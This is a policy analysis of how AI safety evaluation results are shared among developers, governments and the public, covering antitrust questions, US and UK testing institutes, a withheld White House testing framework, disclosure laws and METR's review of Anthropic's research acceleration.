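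Copying is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. US authorities estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Protecting revenue is not among the nine permitted uses. Meserole argues on security grounds that a copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and that if the copier publishes the model, anyone can use it to attack computer systems without being stopped. Meserole also testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The narrower lead does not show how much distillation contributed, since foreign developers also do their own research.

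Both motives are probably real. One test of how much security matters to the members is whether they share their warnings with American developers outside the Forum. A copier that cannot access the members' models may be able to learn nearly as much from a comparable model whose developer was not warned, so if the members' main concern is security, they should want to warn that developer even though it competes with them.

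### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. A Just Security article says that some sharing about AI security risks is presumably legal, but argues that legal uncertainty discourages it. A researcher who finds a flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company quickly, but a lawyer needs time to assess the legal risk and has little reason to approve the call. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

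Miller, a lawyer at V&E, sees more room under existing law, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The Forum's history supports both sides. Its members have exchanged information since 2025 without a new law, but they needed about a year of work with lawyers and experts to define what they could share, and they still avoid some subjects. Existing law seems to work fairly well for a prepared exchange between large companies, but less well for an urgent call or for a start-up with no antitrust lawyer.

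In July 2026, four members of Congress from both parties proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill is modeled on the 2015 law on cyberthreats but covers AI risks that law does not specifically address, including help with weapons, copying by hostile countries, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Covering that last risk would give companies a clear legal basis for sharing many serious alignment results. Under the Forum's categories, that basis is in doubt.

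The bill would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays in releasing models. A company relying on this protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information, and would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. People at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, conclude in a Just Security article that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely.

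Agreeing to delay a release poses more risk to competition than sharing a test result. A company that learns of a danger can still decide for itself what to do, but customers lose a choice if several companies agree to wait. Congress could protect sharing from antitrust liability without protecting agreements to delay, and would then need fewer safeguards. But a company may hesitate to delay a dangerous model if it expects its competitors to release theirs.

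Private lawsuits are one reason guidance from the agencies might not be enough. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and is not about sharing test results, but it may make lawyers more nervous about any contact between competitors.

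### Developers outside the club

SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any start-up or smaller developer. In a simplified case where each of the six members finds ten different jailbreaks and shares them all, every member can block 60. An outsider that finds ten of its own can block only those, so attackers have a reason to switch to its model.

A club can reasonably start small, because trust and security are harder to maintain in a larger one. Foreign members would also raise legal questions, and Meserole has asked the US government to clarify what companies may share under export control and antitrust law. But the reasons for a small club apply mainly to transcripts, elicitation methods and unreleased models. A member that has repaired a flaw could offer the repair, and a test for the flaw, to any developer that agrees to keep them confidential.

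A club that also sets standards poses a greater threat to outsiders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to those companies writing them.

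Hassabis says such a body needs a great deal of money for skilled staff and computing power, and that most of it will probably have to come from the industry. That is a reason for large companies to pay, but not for them to control the tests. The same test can cost a small developer a much larger share of its budget than it costs Google, and the companies that design it can favour methods they already use. Seats for smaller developers and fees that rise with revenue would partly address these problems. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

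## How results are shared with governments and between them

Governments can test AI models as well as receive test results from the companies that develop them. The US and British institutes test new models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Each government then has to decide whether to share its results with the developer, other agencies, its allies or the public.

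### What the companies and the US centre exchange

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, describes the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The two institutes already had a memorandum on joint work, according to FedScoop. The companies' memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could stop providing models.

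In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the invented biology test from the first section, this would be the version that scored 74% rather than 58%. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

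Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It has grown since. A company that gives its model to one office should therefore expect several agencies to learn what the model can do. This is mostly an advantage for a biology result, because these agencies employ people who can judge the threat and prepare for it. The agencies are also used to keeping secrets, although each has many staff who might read the result.

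The company gets feedback, which can be valuable if government specialists know about threats that its own staff do not. Classified testing limits this benefit, because an agency may be able to tell a developer that its model is worryingly good at hacking but not show which tasks the model solved. The developer then has little information to help it fix the problem. The warning signs that the nuclear agency wrote for Anthropic are one way around this, but they took a year of work.

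Neither announcement explains who decides what to publish. In late 2024, under that year's memoranda, the American and British institutes jointly published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases after the company had released the model. The US centre later published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models. The events of 2026 suggest that the White House can stop the centre from publishing, whatever the agreements contain.

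### How the public reports stopped

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The partners' early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure. The government's access would come with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement for new models.

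An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The Commerce Department still had only a secondary role in the new process, although its centre had been testing models for almost two years.

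The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing, and it lets agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to unnamed sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal a week later and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The sources said the centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The directive came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

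A White House spokeswoman, speaking on the record, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. But there is now little doubt that the reports have stopped. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and in November the Associated Press stated as fact that the centre no longer published its research.

That article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a weak institution. The centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent director. The government had hired and fired one within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report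 informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Some work still reaches the public through the centre's partners. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Other evaluators may find the benchmark useful, but it does not replace the government's own findings about particular models.

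### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave the agencies until about 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Reuters that the details of the tests were final, but did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day the administration discussed the framework with AI companies in Washington. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document, but was unsure whether it was final or still a draft.

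The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It soon sued to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

Calling the regime "de facto" has some basis. According to Forlini, in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before allowing their release. A developer that knows about this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

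In September the government handed over 132 pages of records. These revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse
- documents identifying the trusted partners
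- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

The June order directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with industry, and GOLD EAGLE appears to be that clearinghouse. Under the order, it would check flaws, decide which were most urgent and help distribute the repairs, much as an ISAC distributes warnings.

On 30 October the government refused by letter to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) in full and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. It did so despite having reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

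The government did have to provide an index of what it was withholding. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. To justify withholding it, the government cites Exemption 1 (classified national security information), Exemption 3 (information that another law requires or allows agencies to keep secret) and Exemption 5 (privileged material such as internal deliberations).

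Exemption 5 is the easiest of these to challenge. Courts generally let agencies withhold drafts and advice but not the rules they have adopted, so it matters whether the framework was final. The document's date fits the official's statement to Reuters that the details were settled, but does not prove it was the last version. Even if Protect Democracy won that argument, the government could still rely on the other two exemptions.

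### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tests themselves. A classified hacking test may contain working attack methods, and it would lose its value if developers, American or foreign, could train on its questions. A public threshold would create a similar problem, since a developer could avoid the government's review by choosing a version of its model that fell just below the threshold.

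Timing is another reason to withhold results. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, publishing a report on this ability before anyone has repaired the flaws shows attackers where to look. The 30-day period would lose much of its purpose if the government announced its findings on the first day. Companies may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they trust the government to keep the results to itself.

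Halting publication completely has one advantage over publishing selectively, because readers can't infer anything about a particular model when results are missing for all of them. But the public also loses every warning, whereas a fixed reporting format like the one discussed earlier would still provide some.

These arguments do not cover everything the government withholds. The order's classified process deals with cyber capabilities, whereas the centre's public reports had also covered other subjects. The framework is a set of rules rather than a test result, and knowing how a company applies for review or how long the review takes seems unlikely to help an attacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The document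 may contain thresholds or other sensitive details, but the government could black those out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk of mistakes. The director of the NSA controls both the standard for a covered model and the decision on whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the process can catch an error. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although trusted partners get the most advanced models first.

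The Federation proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the Pentagon, assess the testing standards. They have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

This is a good way to find technical errors without exposing the questions, as FrontierMath's auditors did for a private mathematics test. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which funds these centres, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the AI companies. The public also would not learn what the tests had found.

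The Associated Press reports that other critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. If the centre still published its results, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing such interference, for example by comparing its findings with those of other evaluators.

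The same article compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. Crash data do not help anyone build a more dangerous car, so the comparison supports publishing headline findings about AI models but not transcripts or attack methods. In one very limited disclosure, the British government reported that UK AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. Attackers cannot use that number, but readers cannot tell from it how serious the flaws were or which companies had fixed them.

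### Which results one government should give another

Under Thurnherr's 2025 framework, the American and British institutes would first ask whether sharing information would build trust, increase other institutes' capacity or help countries agree about risks. If so, they would ask whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. They should share it if the answer to both questions is clearly no. If the risks are clearly high, they should treat it as "high trust" information and keep it from the network of institutes. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

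| Thurnherr's category | Examples | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Several national institutes use UK AISI's Inspect software |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, risk forecasts, results for released models | The US and UK institutes jointly published results in 2024; the US centre had stopped publishing by late 2026 |
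| High trust | Access to unreleased models, results for those models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | The White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from the UK, then reportedly reversed course |

Thurnherr expects sharing to help companies as well as governments. If institutes agree on how to test models, a developer does not have to meet ten sets of conflicting demands, and it has less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. But a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

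In the invented biology test, the 74% score would be high-trust information while the model was unreleased. Once the model was on sale, the institutes could consider giving the score to the whole network. They would still have to be more careful with the elicitation method than with the score, because the method might work on other models.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and should be divided further. One way is to divide them by the layers of a result. Before a model's release, an institute could tell its foreign counterparts that the model might help with laboratory work, but give the score and the analysis only to a close ally. A health ministry could then begin to prepare without learning enough about the model to interest a competitor.

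### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that the administration had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Asked for a reason, the official said it was "because they're American companies". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

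The public evidence is consistent with these accounts. Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Anthropic's announcement said that only a group of US organisations had access and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions.

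On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the government restored access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the policy really had applied to every new model, the restriction could have begun much earlier.

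Thurnherr's framework fits part of this episode. It places access to unreleased models in the most sensitive category, and the White House evidently agreed that it was sensitive. The framework also suggests that a trusted ally might receive more than the wider network does. Britain was the obvious candidate, and the reported reversal is consistent with that.

The framework's main risks were leaks and a loss of trust by the companies, but the official mentioned neither in the explanation. The administration wanted a head start for American defenders, which is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in government software, because agencies need time to repair them. But Britain often uses the same software, so the head start would delay British defenders by the same number of days. A British test might also find a danger that the American tests had missed.

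The US may not need an exclusive testing period to get a head start. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If the US government tests it alone for 30 days, UK AISI has ten days left, which is more than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually too short for a thorough test. If both begin at once, each has 40 days, and the US can still ask UK AISI not to pass anything on until American agencies have made their repairs.

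The dispute also involved a decision outside Thurnherr's framework, which addresses what an institute should do with information it already has. The companies had been giving models to UK AISI directly, and the White House reportedly asked them to stop. Even if the American and British institutes had trusted each other completely, they could still have lost the ability to compare results. Thurnherr does warn that both institutes could lose their advantage in access to information and that the framework would need frequent revision.

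Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI can no longer take early access to models for granted, because it has no legal power to demand it, and should develop other strengths. Their suggestions include helping British testing firms and doing more research on how to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. This work would make the institute useful even without early access, but it would not replace independent testing of the most capable models before release.

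### Canada and the international network

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about advanced models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

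This follows Thurnherr's advice to share the most sensitive material with a trusted ally through secure channels. It does not solve the problem that the September dispute exposed. The companies that build the most capable models are mainly American, and neither partner gains a right to test those models. Britain can share its findings with Canada, but it will have less to share if it has no access to the models. The governments have also agreed only to explore coordinated testing.

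The wider network of institutes has gone further in joint testing, but with less sensitive material. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and agreed to share research findings and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". In the network's first joint exercise, institutes from the US, Britain and Singapore led tests of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. The tests covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.

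A second exercise, in 2025, examined how well the safeguards of two downloadable models worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated thousands of prompts and compared the judgements of human reviewers with those of an AI grader. A third exercise that year tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The main purpose of both was to improve testing methods rather than to rank the models.

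Pooling work makes sense because one institute would struggle to find enough reviewers to judge harmful answers in ten languages, while each member can supply speakers of its own languages. Joint tests also show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. This joint work belongs in Thurnherr's first two categories. It provides little evidence about whether the network could protect results for a dangerous unreleased model, because the members have mostly worked with models that outsiders could also test.

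### What compulsory access would change

When testing is voluntary, companies can punish a government that shares too much by no longer taking part, which favours secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government feedback is worth 10 units to a developer and that the developer loses 40 if the government publishes a bad result. It will take part only if it thinks the chance of a bad result is below 25%, because 25% of 40 is 10. Publishing bad results would therefore keep away the developers most likely to have a dangerous model.

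Now suppose that the government promises confidentiality and there is a 10% chance that a bad result leaks. Even a developer that is certain of a bad result expects to lose only 4, so every developer joins, including those whose models most need testing. If the law requires every developer to take part, however, the government doesn't have to offer secrecy to get cooperation, and it can publish its headline findings without losing access to the models.

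The example leaves out what a company risks by refusing to be tested. Customers may become suspicious of it, and the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the US government has other ways to apply pressure. A company that cooperates only because the law forces it to might hand over just what the law specifies, whereas a willing one might also mention an odd result it isn't required to report.

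Thurnherr recognised that the institutes would have less need to stay on good terms with companies if they gained the power to demand information. The risk of leaks would remain and could increase, because the government would hold results from every major developer. Such a power would therefore be a reason to publish more headline results and summaries, but it would not make sharing transcripts or elicitation methods safer.

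In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, including any that require developers to publish safety information.

| Proposal | Main difference | Possible effect on evaluation results |
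|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | The regulator could learn more about a model without having a fixed standard to judge it by |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A refusal or an unusual delay could reveal a bad result |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could see internal results that a company would not have volunteered |

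An approval requirement would make it difficult to keep the headline result secret. Suppose the regulator usually approved safe models in 10 days but spent 60 on dangerous ones. If a model had not been approved by day 11, competitors and attackers who knew when the developer had applied could guess that it was dangerous. The regulator could prevent this by taking the same time over every model, but that would delay the safe ones. It could also announce the reason for a refusal in general terms, which would be fairer to the developer than leaving everyone to guess.

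Evaluators inside a company could see alignment results for models that it uses only internally, which pre-release tests would miss. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then have to give more weight to harm to outsiders, which members of a sharing club tend to ignore, but they might also become more careful about what their staff put in writing. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

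The administration has already moved towards requiring developers to share one kind of information. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports help the government respond after something has gone wrong, but it does not learn from them that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability.

Any new law would also need rules for handling the results. A company that cannot withdraw will want legal limits on who may read them and penalties for officials who leak them. The law should also specify which findings the regulator must publish, because otherwise the White House could order another halt. A regulator would need far more than CAISI's $10 million a year to test every advanced model and protect what it learned.

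A US law would not give Britain access. Parliament could require companies that sell AI models in the UK to submit them for testing, but a developer might respond by delaying their release there. The US government could also forbid American companies from handing over their models. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. If it did so again, an American company might be unable to obey both governments, and would probably obey its own. Compulsory testing in Britain would therefore depend on an agreement with the US government.

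## What reaches the public and outside reviewers

People outside the companies and agencies learn about a model's tests mainly from documents its developer writes, especially system cards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that the risk from their current models is acceptable. These reports often have a longer internal version, which an outside reviewer has sometimes read.

### From internal report to public document

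A small change of wording in the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report hid important detail about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made this research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

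METR read both the public and private versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for an estimate of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

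Developers can also publish outsiders' comments in their own documents. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary opens with a list of the evidence.

| Evidence METR used | What the list tells readers | What they would need to check it |
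|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark results | There were 212 benchmarks | The scores and the test conditions |
| A questionnaire | It covered capabilities and "control factors" | The questions and answers |
| An interview | It was with someone from Anthropic's AI R&D Intel team | A record of the conversation |
| METR's own tests | The names of the tasks, such as a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly | Scores, prompts and transcripts |
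| Access to the model | API access for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible | Nothing more |

The list outlines the methods and the conditions of access, but it omits the scores, transcripts, test items and elicitation methods that would let a reader redo the analysis. It does show that METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests itself, in half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. Readers can use these facts to decide how much weight to give METR's judgement, but they can't see what Anthropic changed in the draft.

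### What the law requires

The law can require a company to publish information, which makes it a public good, or to file it confidentially with officials, which amounts to a sharing club with one compulsory recipient. The main rules in California, New York and the EU do both.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It sends summaries of the risks from models it uses internally only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these filings through a records request.

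A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years, but does not have to file it with the state.

The requirement to publish summaries gives developers a lot of discretion over what to include. In the invented biology test from the first section, the developer could probably comply by publishing the headline finding and leaving out both scores. Publishing only the 58% from plain prompting would be riskier, since SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety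 Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The main remaining differences are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

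The EU relies more on confidential filing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the code of practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, with evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials see part of the transcripts. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

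| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework; detailed report on each model | Applies to signatories; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |

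The EU's approach is in theory better for checking a developer's claims, because an official with sample transcripts can notice a badly run test. But it helps the public only if the AI Office acts on what it reads or tells people about it. California gives outsiders less detail than the EU gives its officials, but anyone can criticise what is disclosed.

### Studies of what companies disclose

The effect of a law that refers to a company's framework depends on what the framework promises. A December 2025 review by the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the reviewers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

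A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median one was widest in risk governance, where they would score 75% and 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken a commitment.

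The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The reviewers checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework that supplied the criteria, so the scores partly measure agreement with the reviewers' own ideal. The study's evidence that commitments are vague does not depend on that ideal, however, because readers can check the quotations themselves.

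A second study looked at the test results companies publish. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Suppose model A can correctly answer 4% of a set of dangerous questions and refuses none. Model B can correctly answer 74% but refuses 95% of them, so it also scores about 4%. If the developers publish only these scores, the models look equally safe. Then someone finds a jailbreak that gets past 90% of refusals. Model A still scores 4%, but model B now refuses only 9.5% of the questions and scores about 67%.

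A reader who knows only that model B scored 74% before safeguards can't tell whether it is safe to offer through a monitored service. Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination of scores would mean for release.

| | Released model refuses dangerous requests | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
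| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe through a controlled service, but not for download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They found few companies that reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for weapons risks but did not define the term or report results with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, although customers could remove its safeguards by training it further. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested.

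The survey covers old models, so it is a poor guide to any company's current reports. When it was done, most outside evaluators tested only safeguarded models, but companies now often give the US testing centre versions with fewer safeguards. A government that receives such a model may not publish the result, so the public may still be unable to fill in the table. Bowen and colleagues would accept some secrecy, but they want companies to give the full results to approved government bodies and at least tell the public whether a model crossed a stated threshold.

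Even a detailed report may fail to justify its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) judged that this was true of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions, and because METR had earlier found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

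METR's full review adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. An unsupported conclusion can still be correct, and METR agreed in November that the risk from the July models was low. But in May METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking a possibility, and that possibility became the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic over the summer.

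### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

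METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled, that would put Anthropic at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

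METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors progress faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

How well a reader can check METR's work varies from claim to claim.

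| Claim | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | A benchmark index growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8); other ways of analysing it give 1.1 to 2.9 | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
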